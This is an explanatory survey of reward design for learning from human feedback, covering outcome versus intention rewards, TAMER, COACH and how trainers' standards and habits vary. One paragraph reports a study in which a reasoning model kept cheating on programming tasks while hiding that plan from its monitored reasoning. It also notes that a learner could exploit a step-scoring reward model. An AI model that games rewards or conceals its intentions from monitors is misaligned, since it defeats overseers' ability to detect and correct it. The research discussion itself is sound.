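Developers who train language models to solve mathematics problems face a similar choice. They can reward each step of a model's written reasoning or only the final answer. Rewarding each step shows the model where it went wrong, but someone has to judge the steps. Rewarding only the answer is easier, but it sometimes rewards faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer.

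*DeepSeek-R1*, by the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025), describes training a model mainly with rewards for correct final answers. One version's score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The researchers had also tried rewarding individual steps, but found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct. They also warned that the learner could exploit a model trained to score the steps. Much the same reasons for rewarding outcomes apply to robots.

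The analogy with language models fails in several ways. A robot can choose the right action and still fail because its gripper slips, and such cases are the main reason to reward a robot's intentions at all. They have almost no equivalent in a language model, which writes down the steps it chooses and will reach the correct answer if every step is correct. A language model can also make the thousands of attempts that outcome-based learning may require without breaking anything, whereas a robot that needs 100 tries of each method has to physically make coffee each time.

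Rewarding a step of reasoning is closer to rewarding an action than an intention, because the model has already written the step. A nearer equivalent to rewarding intentions is to reward or punish the plans a model writes before it acts. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, penalised a model when its written reasoning showed it planned to cheat on programming tasks. After enough of this training, the model often kept cheating but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning. A robot could likewise learn to hide its plans if its display is trained to win approval, which is a reason to use rewards for plans to train only its choice of actions.

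### When to use each, and why to keep them separate

Intention-based reward is most useful when failures are dangerous or expensive, when luck strongly affects the outcome, and when the trainer understands the task better than the robot does. It requires the robot to show its real plans. These conditions are most likely early in training, when the robot has made only a few attempts and any competent adult knows more than it does about a task like carrying coffee.

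Rewarding the outcome is better when the robot can easily repeat a task and anyone can see whether it worked. It becomes more valuable as the robot makes more attempts and the remaining choices become too similar for the trainer to rank. It is also better when the robot plans well but fails because of its movements, as long as its software can adjust them. But the reward has to be for real success, not for a result that only looks successful to the trainer or a reward model.

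Most tasks meet some of the conditions that favour rewarding the intention and some that favour rewarding the outcome, which is a reason to collect separate signals. Suppose the robot chooses the right spot, but its grip slips and the coffee spills. With a single "bad" button, the trainer has to summarise all of this in one number. With separate signals for the choice, the grip and the spill, each part of the robot's software could learn from the one that concerns it.

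| Signal | After a good plan and a slip | What the robot should adjust | Who or what could provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | +1 | Which action it selects | The trainer, from an announcement or display |
| Execution | −1 | Grip, speed and timing | The robot's own sensors, or the trainer |
| Outcome | −1 | Its estimate of how often this plan and movement succeed together | The trainer, or a program that detects success |

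Knox makes a related recommendation for programmed rewards. Designers should first write a reward function that measures what they want, and keep any extra reward for good behaviour separate from it. They can then plot both during training to see whether the robot is earning more of the extra reward while getting worse at the task. Of eight papers on self-driving cars that used such extra rewards, none explicitly described keeping them separate.

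Separate signals can also have separate discount factors: 0 for approval of a plan, as in TAMER, and close to 1 for a success label, which has to affect much earlier actions. If a designer adds the two signals and uses a high discount factor for the total, the approval of plans may create a positive reward cycle.

The main drawback is more work for the trainer, who may also press the wrong button. The robot's sensors could do some of this work. For example, a sensor in the gripper might detect a slip before the trainer sees any coffee spill. The trainer would then need to judge only the plan and the final result.

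Separate signals would also help to find the trainer's mistakes. Suppose the trainer approves of a plan and the sensors show that the robot carried it out correctly, but the coffee spills in 12 of 16 attempts. A weak grip did not cause the spills, and four successes are too few for a plan that should work two times in three. Either the trainer has misjudged the plan or something in the kitchen has changed. If the robot had stored only the sum of the trainer's presses, nobody could tell this case apart from a good plan carried out with a weak grip.

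## What happens when the trainer's standard rises as the robot improves?

A trainer may judge the same behaviour differently as the robot improves. If the coffee robot has dropped every cup so far, its owner may press "good" the first time it delivers a half-full cup. Once it usually delivers full cups, the owner may press "bad" for a half-full one.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

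MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people's standards shift in this way. They recruited people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. They told each person that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles. An alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, people gave feedback on a slider like Ho and colleagues', from −50 to +50.

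The dog followed a script and made the trip three times. The first two trips matched the description people had read, but on the third trip every dog was alright. The researchers compared the feedback for the first step of that trip, which was the same step for everyone.

| The dog's first two trips | Mean feedback for the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
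| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but those trainers might just have been tired. Tiredness could explain a smaller reward, but not why one group rewarded a step that the others punished.

A rising standard causes trouble for methods that treat the trainer's feedback on an action as fixed. TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted reward, may compare rewards given at different times. Suppose the coffee robot's clumsy way of carrying the cup earned +0.8 when the alternative was dropping it, and a better way earns only +0.3 now that the trainer expects full cups. TAMER will choose the clumsy way until the trainer punishes it. If a learner instead treats each press as evidence about the right action, a +1 and a later −1 for the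 same step cancel out, and its estimate returns to what it was before either press.

### Judging an action against the robot's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that trainers judge an action by its advantage over the robot's usual behaviour:

*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

*V*(*s*) is the average of the action-values, weighted by how often the robot chooses each action. Suppose the coffee robot can run with the cup (worth 0), walk holding it in one gripper (worth 5) or walk holding it in both (worth 10). These values stay the same, and only how often the robot chooses each action changes.

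| The robot's habit | *V*(*s*) | Advantage of running | Advantage of one gripper | Advantage of both grippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always runs | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Uses one gripper half the time and both half the time | 7.5 | −7.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| Almost always uses both grippers | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Using one gripper earns +5 while the robot habitually runs, and −5 once it habitually uses both grippers. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar argument to show that advantage matches three strategies that behaviour analysts teach trainers. Under these strategies, rewards for a good action shrink as the learner adopts it, larger improvements earn larger rewards, and an imperfect action can earn a reward at first and a punishment later.

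Rewards that shrink as the robot improves save the trainer work. Once the coffee robot always uses both grippers, the right feedback is 0, so the trainer can stop pressing. Shrinking rewards also remove the need for a separate training mode, like the one the trainer of the robot Nexi switched on and off.

The dog experiment only partly fits this account. If people were judging by advantage, the alright step should have received about 0 after alright behaviour and the harshest punishment after good behaviour. Instead, the harshest average came after alright behaviour, although the difference between those two groups could be due to chance. People in the alright group had already seen the dog take the long way round twice, so they may have been punishing it for ignoring their feedback. They may also have been judging the dog against the shortest route rather than its own habits.

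### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an actor-critic program, the actor is the policy and the critic is a second component that scores the actor's choices. Najar and Chetouani give the usual score, which is called the temporal-difference error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

If δ is positive, the action turned out better than expected, and the program makes that action more likely. If the critic's value estimates are accurate, δ equals the advantage on average. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback in place of δ.

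The policy has adjustable numbers, θ, that determine the probability of each action. At each moment, COACH does the following:

1. It chooses an action at random, using the policy's current probabilities.
2. It looks up the action it took *d* steps ago, because the trainer needs time to react. It works out which change in θ would make that action more likely, written ∇π(*s*, *a*), and divides this by π(*s*, *a*). Without the division, actions that the robot often takes would get more updates just because they are common.
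3. It adds the result to a running record called an eligibility trace, after shrinking what was already there: *e* ← λ*e* + ∇π(*s*, *a*)/π(*s*, *a*).
4. If the trainer has given feedback *f*, it changes the policy: θ ← θ + α*f e*, where α sets the size of the change.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction because the preferences in θ are both 0. It turns left and the trainer presses "good" (+1). With α = 0.2, the preference for left rises by 0.1 and the preference for right falls by 0.1, so the probability of turning left rises to 55%. Pressing "bad" would have lowered it to 45%, and no feedback would have left it at 50%. COACH doesn't store a predicted reward for turning left, so it has no earlier estimate to compare with new feedback.

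The trace lets a button press affect earlier actions too. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the credit fades for older actions. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, with λ = 0.95, an action from one second earlier gets about a fifth of the credit the latest one gets. With λ = 0.9999, an action from a minute earlier still gets about 83%. COACH can keep several traces at once, and the trainer chooses between them, for example by using a different button.

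### What convergence promises

COACH is "convergent" because its basic update leads to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. This holds if the trainer's feedback for each action averages *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *v*(*s*), where *v*(*s*) can be any amount that is the same for every action in that state. When *v*(*s*) = *V*(*s*), this average is the advantage.

A local optimum may not be the best policy. A robot that has become skilled with one gripper might have to spill more coffee for a while before it does better with two. The proof also doesn't limit how many presses the trainer will need, and it assumes that the trainer knows how good each action is. To give advantage feedback, the trainer must know the robot's habits too. MacGlashan and colleagues note that knowing them would mean looking inside the robot, whereas a real trainer has to estimate them by watching. *Assessing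 Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied how programs learn from people more than how people can tell whether their feedback improved a policy.

In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found another gap in COACH. It weights late updates in an attempt the same as early ones, so it acts as if the discount factor, γ, were 1. Suppose one route earns 4 now and 10 on the next step, and another earns 10 now and nothing afterwards. The first is worth 4 + 10γ, so the second is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH would still prefer the first. Shah and colleagues therefore multiply each update by γ^*t*, where *t* is the number of steps since the attempt began. They prove that this version, E-COACH, converges whether the feedback is an ordinary reward, a verdict of right (1) or wrong (0),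 or an advantage.

The proof for right-or-wrong verdicts compares policies by adding up a reward of 1 for each correct action, without end, so it doesn't cover a task like the corridor with the door, where the rewards stop once the robot finishes. The proofs also require the trainer to follow one of the three schemes consistently, but real trainers may mix them.

### Accidents under a rising standard

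COACH can tolerate some luck in the outcomes because the feedback only needs to be right on average. Suppose setting the cup down from the front works two times in three, and the robot has learned to do this every time. If a delivery is worth 1 and a spill 0, the robot's average result is worth 2/3. A trainer who judges each outcome against that average would give +1/3 for a delivery and −2/3 for a spill. Since deliveries are twice as common as spills, the feedback averages zero, and the robot keeps its good habit.

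A person is unlikely to be so precise. As the robot improves, the trainer may stop praising ordinary deliveries but still press "bad" (−1) after every spill. The average feedback for setting the cup down is then −1/3. If the trainer gives no feedback when the robot leaves the coffee on the counter, that action averages 0, and under COACH the robot will gradually learn to leave it there.

Rewarding the intention avoids this problem. When the robot habitually makes the right plan, the plan's advantage is zero whether or not the coffee spills, so the trainer can stay silent in both cases. No experiment seems to have tested how rising standards and accidents combine, but the dice games suggest a risk. People in those games held others responsible for unlucky results and gave them no matching credit for lucky ones.

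### Three kinds of feedback in simulation

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximises long-term reward. The learner had to cross a grid of 40 cells without entering a row of forbidden ones. A program supplied the feedback in one of three forms, and the researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
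|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in forbidden cells | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace, learned reasonably with λ = 0.9 |
| Verdicts: the same, plus +1 for each correct step | Failed because of positive reward cycles | Learned well | Learned almost as well as TAMER |
| Advantage over the learner's current policy | Mostly struggled, and still did badly after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never reached the goal in time in 29% of runs | Learned best |

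Of the three, only COACH could learn from every type of feedback, though it needed a trace for the first type. The program had access to the learner's policy and could calculate the exact advantage from it, so the last row doesn't show how well COACH would learn from a person's rough estimate. When Shah and colleagues later gave advantage feedback in a grid of 100 cells, TAMER again had difficulty, but Q-learning did well this time.

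### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

The test on a physical robot used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, could not see what the robot's software perceived, and used a Nintendo Wii controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The delay, *d*, was six steps, or about 0.2 seconds. The +1 and −1 buttons used the trace that faded within seconds, and the +4 button used the trace that lasted for minutes.

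| Behaviour | What the robot had to do | COACH | TAMER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push–pull | Approach a pink ball when it is far away, back off when it is near | Learned | Learned |
| Hide | Back away from the ball when it is near, turn away when it is far | Learned | Learned |
| Ball following | Go to the ball | Learned | Learned |
| Alternate | Go back and forth between the ball and a cylinder | Learned | Failed |
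| Cylinder navigation | Go to the cylinder | Learned | Failed |

With COACH, each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. The trainer used more advanced methods to teach "alternate" and cylinder navigation, though these behaviours are not necessarily harder to perform. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and then turn away from it, and separately taught it to do the same with the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot went back and forth between them. For cylinder navigation, the robot had already learned to follow the ball, so the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and then gave a single +4 reward, which reinforced the whole trip. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

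TAMER failed at cylinder navigation because its credit window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds is too short to cover a whole trip. It failed at "alternate" because it lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder.

The study shows that COACH can work on a real robot with a noisy camera, but it is weak evidence that COACH is better than TAMER for most people. The only trainer knew how COACH worked and used strategies that suited it. Someone who had trained the cylinder task step by step, without a lure, might have succeeded with TAMER. That approach may not need an expert, since *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), a doctoral thesis by one of COACH's designers, reports that non-experts can divide complex tasks into simpler ones. The thesis also presents the dog experiment, which is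 the same study and not a replication.

### When a reward makes the robot stop doing the right thing

MacGlashan and colleagues used a simple case to show how TAMER forgets. The TurtleBot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which TAMER added together into one large reward. The trainer then taught it to move forward when the cylinder was alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it one ordinary reward for this, it started to move forward.

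Suppose, using invented numbers, that TAMER predicts a reward of 3 for staying and 2.8 for moving forward. The robot stays, and the trainer gives +1. If the program adjusts its prediction by a fifth of the error, the prediction for staying falls to 2.6, and moving forward now has the highest predicted reward. TAMER lowers its prediction whenever the reward is smaller than predicted, even if the reward is positive. With COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

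The fault appears only when rewards vary in size. If every reward were +1, the prediction would never rise above 1, so another +1 could not lower it. But a trainer might give several quick presses for the first success and only one for the tenth, which would make the later reward smaller. A trainer who naturally gives smaller rewards as the robot improves could therefore teach a TAMER robot to abandon what it does well.

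### Learning from camera images

MacGlashan and colleagues had designed the TurtleBot's image features by hand to pick out the colours of the ball and cylinder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to learn from whole images in the video game Minecraft. Two of the researchers used fewer than 100 presses over 10 to 15 minutes to teach a character to find a gold block and, in a separate task, to patrol the edge of a room clockwise.

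The original COACH could become so likely to repeat one action that no amount of feedback would change its behavior. The newer Deep COACH keeps the probabilities of its actions fairly close together, so that a few presses can change which action is most likely. It also stores the stretch of up to ten steps before each press and learns from it repeatedly, much as Deep TAMER reuses its feedback.

Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to find the block reliably. On patrol, Deep COACH circled the room, while Deep TAMER stopped often. Both sometimes forgot what they had learned. Deep COACH occasionally wandered into the middle of the room but almost always recovered after a few more updates. In some runs, Deep TAMER never recovered.

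The two trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, and almost none once it behaved correctly. Arumugam and colleagues see this as a sign that feedback depends on the learner's policy. But both trainers knew the theory behind the algorithm, so their habits are weak evidence of how other people train. The researchers left tests with non-experts to future work.

### Has advantage held up as a model of feedback?

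There is fairly good evidence that trainers' standards shift. People who trained dogs in a virtual garden gave smaller rewards after a run of perfect days, though players in Sophie's Kitchen rewarded Sophie more often as it improved.

The evidence that people's feedback equals the advantage is much weaker. In any state, the average advantage of a robot's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, is zero, so a trainer who gave exact advantage feedback would reward and punish in equal total amounts. Yet nearly all the trainers whose records Knox and Stone examined gave more reward than punishment. Some of the extra reward could come from trainers comparing an improving robot with how it used to behave, but that doesn't explain why they rewarded Tetris programs that kept playing very badly.

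In theory, this generosity does no harm to COACH. An extra reward that is the same for every action is part of *v*(*s*), and its effects cancel out as long as the robot chooses its actions at random. Deep COACH, however, always takes the most probable action, because its designers found that trainers could not follow a mixture of actions. A generous trainer would therefore keep reinforcing whatever the robot already does, though the limit on how far the probabilities can separate should reduce the damage.

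*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) suggests that people may instead be judging how close an attempt is to ideal. Participants watched a robot's attempts, some of them flawed, and gave each an ordinary score and an estimate of how much of the task was done. The ordinary scores reflected how close the attempt was to ideal, and fell sharply even for mistakes that the robot could fix. The progress estimates showed more reliably whether the task was complete, and for failed attempts they varied less between people, with a standard deviation of 15.6 compared with 28.3 for the scores. A score that measures distance from an ideal attempt doesn't depend on the robot's habits, which would also fit the harsh response to the dog that kept taking the long route.

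Researchers still haven't agreed on what feedback is. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* divides methods by whether they treat feedback as similar to a reward or to a value. The 2026 survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* instead sorts methods by whether they add a signal to the task's reward, replace the reward with it, or use it for some related kind of guidance. GUIDE, which adds people's scores to the game's own reward, has worked well in practice.

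Ji and Chen compare only scores given within the same five seconds, which lets them handle a shifting standard without deciding what a score means. They suspected that people reward a program for exploring early on, then penalise the same behaviour later because they expect the program to head for the goal. The scores were less obviously inconsistent in bowling than in the two maze games. They did not test whether the scores changed because the program had improved, and lapses of attention could produce a similar pattern.

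When Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit and compared scores from any part of the session, the programs performed noticeably worse. Unlike COACH, the method with the limit doesn't require the trainer to know the robot's habits, but it can't use the information in a long-term change of standard. If a trainer who used to reward one-gripper carrying now punishes it, the comparisons show only whether the carrying was better or worse than what the robot did a few seconds before or after.

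## How much does it matter who trains the robot?

A trainer's standard can shift during training, but two trainers can also disagree from the start, even if each is consistent. If the coffee robot reaches the table after spilling half the coffee, one owner might give it seven out of ten for getting there, and another might give it three for holding the cup badly. A designer might hope the robot would learn the task from either owner.

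### Thirty-six people score the same robot

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the card game Set. Each card has a number, shape, colour and fill, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, their values are either all the same or all different. A robot with a pointer had to find the only set among 12 cards, and 36 people scored each attempt from 1 to 10. They could see the correct answer, but the researchers did not tell them how to choose a score. The robot followed a script, so everyone judged the same 34 attempts.

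In the script, the robot's answers were nearly right in two different ways. On one board, it picked two of the three correct cards, but its selection broke the rules on all four features. On another, it picked none of the correct cards, but its selection met the rules on three of the four features.

Correct answers earned an average of 9.87. Wrong answers averaged 4.20, and people disagreed about them. For each person, the researchers fitted a formula:

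score = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (correct cards) + *b*₂ × (features that meet the rules)

These formulas explained an average of 84% of the variation in each person's scores. Nine people weighed only the number of correct cards, seven weighed only how closely the selection followed the rules, and 20 weighed both.

This resembles the difference between rewarding an outcome and rewarding a method, although that is an interpretation Georgiou and colleagues do not make. The number of correct cards shows how close the robot came to the answer, but it can be high by luck. The number of rules met shows how far the selection fits the logic of the game, as a good method would require. The parallel is imperfect because both numbers describe the cards the robot picked, not how it chose them.

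### From 3% to 100%

Training a neural network on the raw cards takes far more scores than a person can give, so Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to generate the scores. They trained a separate network on each formula's scores for 10 million random boards of eight cards. Each network then played by picking the three cards with the highest predicted score.

On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set an average of 62.9% of the time, with a range from 3.2% for the worst network to 100% for the best. Random guessing would succeed 1.8% of the time, since there are 56 ways to choose three cards from eight. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, close to the maximum of 47 possible with that average and range, so most of the networks must have either nearly mastered the game or hardly learned it.

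The paper does not report which weights taught best, but the game suggests a possible reason for the gap. Whether three cards meet the rules depends only on those cards, but how many of them are correct depends on the rest of the board, so a network can't predict that number reliably without finding the set. Giving credit for correct cards was reasonable, but it may have made people's scores much harder to learn from.

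Familiarity with machine learning made no significant difference to how well a person's formula taught (*p* = 0.13). Familiarity with artificial intelligence and having played Set before also made no significant difference. But only 12 of the 36 people knew machine learning fairly well, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The formulas were free of errors caused by fatigue or mispressed keys, so the gap between the networks came from differences in what people valued. Real trainers would also make mistakes. In simulations, *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found that the consistency of a trainer's advice mattered much more than its frequency. When consistency was only 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, extra advice slightly reduced the learner's reward. The Set experiment shows that even complete consistency may not be enough.

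The formulas also simplified people's scores. Many people seem to have given a special bonus for getting the answer right, which a straight-line formula can't include. A network trained with their actual scores might have done better or worse.

### What a trainer means by silence

Trainers also differ in when they give feedback at all. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (2015), Loftin, Peng and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds, and the trainer could reward the dog's move, punish it or do nothing. The researchers sorted the training sessions by what the trainer usually did after correct and incorrect moves.

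| Habit | After a correct move | After a wrong move | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 | 446 |
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 | 59 |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 | 4 |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 | 10 |

Trainers differ in what they mean when they give no feedback. A reward-focused trainer withholds reward to mark an action as wrong, while a punishment-focused trainer withholds punishment to mark it as right.

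Many of the volunteers came from online groups for dog trainers, who often reward freely and rarely punish. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The paid workers mostly used both buttons. Some of them trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog, but the learner's appearance made no significant difference.

### How an algorithm can work out the habit

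TAMER ignores silence, which wastes information if the trainer means something by it. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), describe an algorithm that uses it. They assume that the trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ₊ if the move looks correct, and stays silent with probability μ₋ if it looks wrong. The chances of silence are then

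P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the coffee robot comes to a junction where going left and going straight on are equally likely to be correct. It goes left, and the trainer does nothing. Let ε be 0.05, and suppose the trainer is reward-focused, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9. Silence then follows 14% of correct moves and 86% of wrong ones, so the probability that left was correct falls from 50% to 14%. If the trainer is punishment-focused, with the two μ values swapped, that probability rises to 86%. A balanced trainer is silent 10% of the time whether the move is correct or wrong, so the probability stays at 50%.

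The robot can work out the trainer's habit from places where the correct action is already clear. Suppose it has passed an earlier junction four times. The trainer pressed "good" both times it went left and did nothing both times it went straight on. "Good" is evidence for left whatever the trainer's habit, so the robot can treat left as correct there and work out which habit best explains the four responses.

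| Habit | Chance of "good" after a correct move | Chance of silence after a wrong move | Chance of all four responses | Probability of the habit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.855 | 0.86 | 0.541 | 98.6% |
| Balanced | 0.855 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 1.3% |
| Punishment-focused | 0.095 | 0.14 | 0.0002 | 0.03% |

The last column assumes that the three habits seemed equally likely beforehand. After only four responses, the robot can be nearly sure that this trainer's silence means "wrong", and it can use that knowledge at every other junction.

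The researchers tested the idea with simulated trainers in a grid of 225 cells. The table shows the average number of steps the program needed to identify the task.

| Simulated trainer | Program works out the habit | Program assumes a balanced trainer | Program assumes the wrong one-sided habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 66 to 67 |
| Reward-focused | 69 | 153 | Failed in most runs |
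| Punishment-focused | 76 | 191 | Failed in most runs |

These trainers behaved exactly as the algorithm assumes, so the test was easy. But the method also helped when real people trained the dog. The program that worked out the trainer's habit learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the one that assumed a balanced trainer. Most of these people had trained dogs, so the benefit would probably be smaller with trainers who usually press a button after every move.

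The algorithm also assumes that a trainer's habit stays the same. This held in about 85% of sessions in the first volunteer study, but in another 7% a reward-focused trainer became balanced. Loftin and colleagues suggest that once the dog was mostly right, these trainers began to single out its mistakes.

Accidents could mislead this method. A reward-focused trainer who judges outcomes will stay silent after an unlucky spill. A robot that has correctly worked out the trainer's habit will treat that silence as disapproval of a good plan, while TAMER would learn nothing from it.

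### Buttons or a scale?

A scale lets trainers give partial credit, but they may not do so. In an experiment by Senft and colleagues, people taught a virtual robot to bake a cake, rewarding it with a slider that ran from −1 to +1. About two-thirds of their 7,364 rewards were exactly −1, 0 or +1. Senft and colleagues give three possible reasons: the right action was obvious, a slider makes the ends easy to reach, and people had only two seconds to respond. In the Set experiment, where the robot waited for each score and there were many ways to be partly right, people used about seven of the ten numbers on average.

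Limiting the trainer to two buttons reduces noise but hides how strongly they feel. In *From 'Thumbs Up' to '10 out of 10'* (2023), Yu, Aronson and colleagues collected button presses from one group of online workers and numerical scores from another for the same robot task. They concluded that numerical scores help learning "when properly handled". A scale can also help when people compare two attempts. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), a robot learned significantly better when people used a slider to show how much they preferred one attempt than when they only picked the better one. People found picking slightly easier, and did not feel that the slider let them express more.

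Scores are hard to keep consistent. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes a screen that shows the trainer four previously scored attempts similar to the new one. The trainer can revise the old scores or skip an attempt that is hard to judge. A simulated robot learned to press a button from about 300 scores, though only a handful of people tried the system.

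A scale can't fix the problem in the Set experiment, where people used the numbers freely and consistently but to measure different things.

### How a robot's mistakes change the feedback

The same trainer also gives different feedback when a robot fails. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues showed 62 people six videos of a robot arm making a salad. The arm added the right ingredient in two videos. In the other four, it poured from an empty cup, failed to grip the tomatoes, dropped onion outside the bowl or added dishwasher pods. People marked the part of the video their feedback was about. One group chose "good", "bad" or an instruction such as "close gripper", and the other typed comments.

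People marked a shorter part of the video and gave more detail after a mistake than after a success. Those who could choose how to give feedback tended to give verdicts on successes and instructions after mistakes, and they spent longer on the mistakes. The group that typed wrote longer comments about mistakes but did not spend significantly more time on them. In many of these comments, they described only what had gone wrong, not how to fix it.

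A robot with only two buttons would lose this extra detail when the trainer has the most to say. It would also treat each press as feedback on a fixed stretch of time, although people wanted their feedback to cover a shorter stretch after a failure than after a success.

People also used "bad" more often for the dishwasher pods than for the other mistakes. One explained that the problem was "not about movements, more like not knowing a concept". The arm had poured the pods competently but was wrong to choose them, whereas the onion was a good choice that it poured badly. People rated the pods as the worst performance (4.3 on a scale where 5 is very poor) and the dropped onion as the least bad of the four mistakes (3.8). They may have been judging the robot's choice, but detergent in a salad is also a much worse outcome than onion on the table.

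The robot in the videos wasn't learning, so the study can't show how feedback changes as a robot improves. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) found that people step in when the robot's behaviour conflicts with their own idea of the task or the robot. Two trainers with different ideas may therefore step in at different moments.

Those ideas can be wrong. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, interviewed nine people as they watched a program learn to cross a frozen lake. Some thought it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although nothing in its reward concerned safety. A trainer who wants to reward a robot's intention could make the same mistake and reward an intention the robot doesn't have.

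### Teaching the trainer

One remedy is to train people before they train robots. The course that Sun and colleagues gave to novices had a precise aim, because every move of their robot arm had a correct score:

score = −0.01 × (distance from the target² + size of the move²)

with both lengths in millimetres. An arm that is 30 mm from the target and moves 40 mm should get −0.01 × (900 + 1,600) = −25.

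Twenty people took part, ten with guidance and ten without. They practised in five stages, which covered:

- giving equal scores to equal moves from equal distances
- ignoring the direction of the move
- lowering the score as the distance grew
- lowering it as the move grew
- scoring a random mixture of moves

After each score, the guided group saw the correct score on a second bar. Before and after the course, everyone scored eight moves for each of two skills, the fewest the robot's algorithm could learn from. The skills were reaching a point and reaching a line, and the practice covered only reaching a point.

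The researchers measured how far people's scores were from the correct ones, and how far the arm's path was from the path it would have learned from perfect scores.

| Change in the guided group | Reaching a point (practised) | Reaching a line (not practised) |
|---|---|---|
| Error in people's scores | Down 83% | Down 64% |
| Error in the robot's path | Down 89% | Down 70%, but possibly by chance (*p* = 0.27) |

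The group without guidance did not improve significantly at either skill. The paper's summary presents the 70% as a gain in robot learning on unseen skills, but the evidence for that is weak because only the improvement in people's scoring clearly carried over. Sun and colleagues suggest that in the line task several policies earn the same total reward, so the path is a less sensitive measure of teaching.

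The line task was also similar to the point task. Its correct scores follow the same formula, with distance measured to the line instead of the point, so people could reuse almost everything they had learned. A course like this also needs a task with known correct scores, and a robot could learn from those scores without a trainer. The course is therefore worth giving only if the skill transfers to tasks without a formula. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) describes an experiment in which novices teach a robot after their guidance has ended, with a follow-up two months later, but they give demonstrations, not rewards.

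Telling trainers what to do can backfire. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge recorded games of Pac-Man. The participants were silent 30% of the time. Half were then told that the program would take silence as approval, and half that it would take silence as disapproval, and everyone judged mirror images of the same games. A program learned from their feedback and the game's own score. On one of the two boards, it averaged 354 points without feedback and 413 with the original feedback. It averaged only 371 with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant approval. Telling people that silence meant disapproval made little difference (410).

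### Modelling the trainer

The alternative is to let trainers give feedback in their own way and have the program infer what they mean. In the Pac-Man study, the program did better when it treated silence as approval, even with trainers who had been told that it meant disapproval. This doesn't prove that they were using silence to approve. Most of the recorded play was fairly good, so a program that assumed every move was good also beat one that assumed every move was bad. In the dog experiments, silence from a reward-focused trainer meant disapproval. No fixed rule would suit both groups, so there is reason to infer each trainer's habit from the data.

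The results with dog trainers are the best evidence for this approach, because the program learned the whole task about twice as often and the trainers did not have to change anything. But the designer has to know which habits to look for. The formulas in the Set experiment captured most of what each person valued from only 34 scores per person, but only because the researchers had guessed in advance that two factors would matter. People watching a robot in a kitchen might care about many more, such as speed, noise, spills and the angle of the cup.

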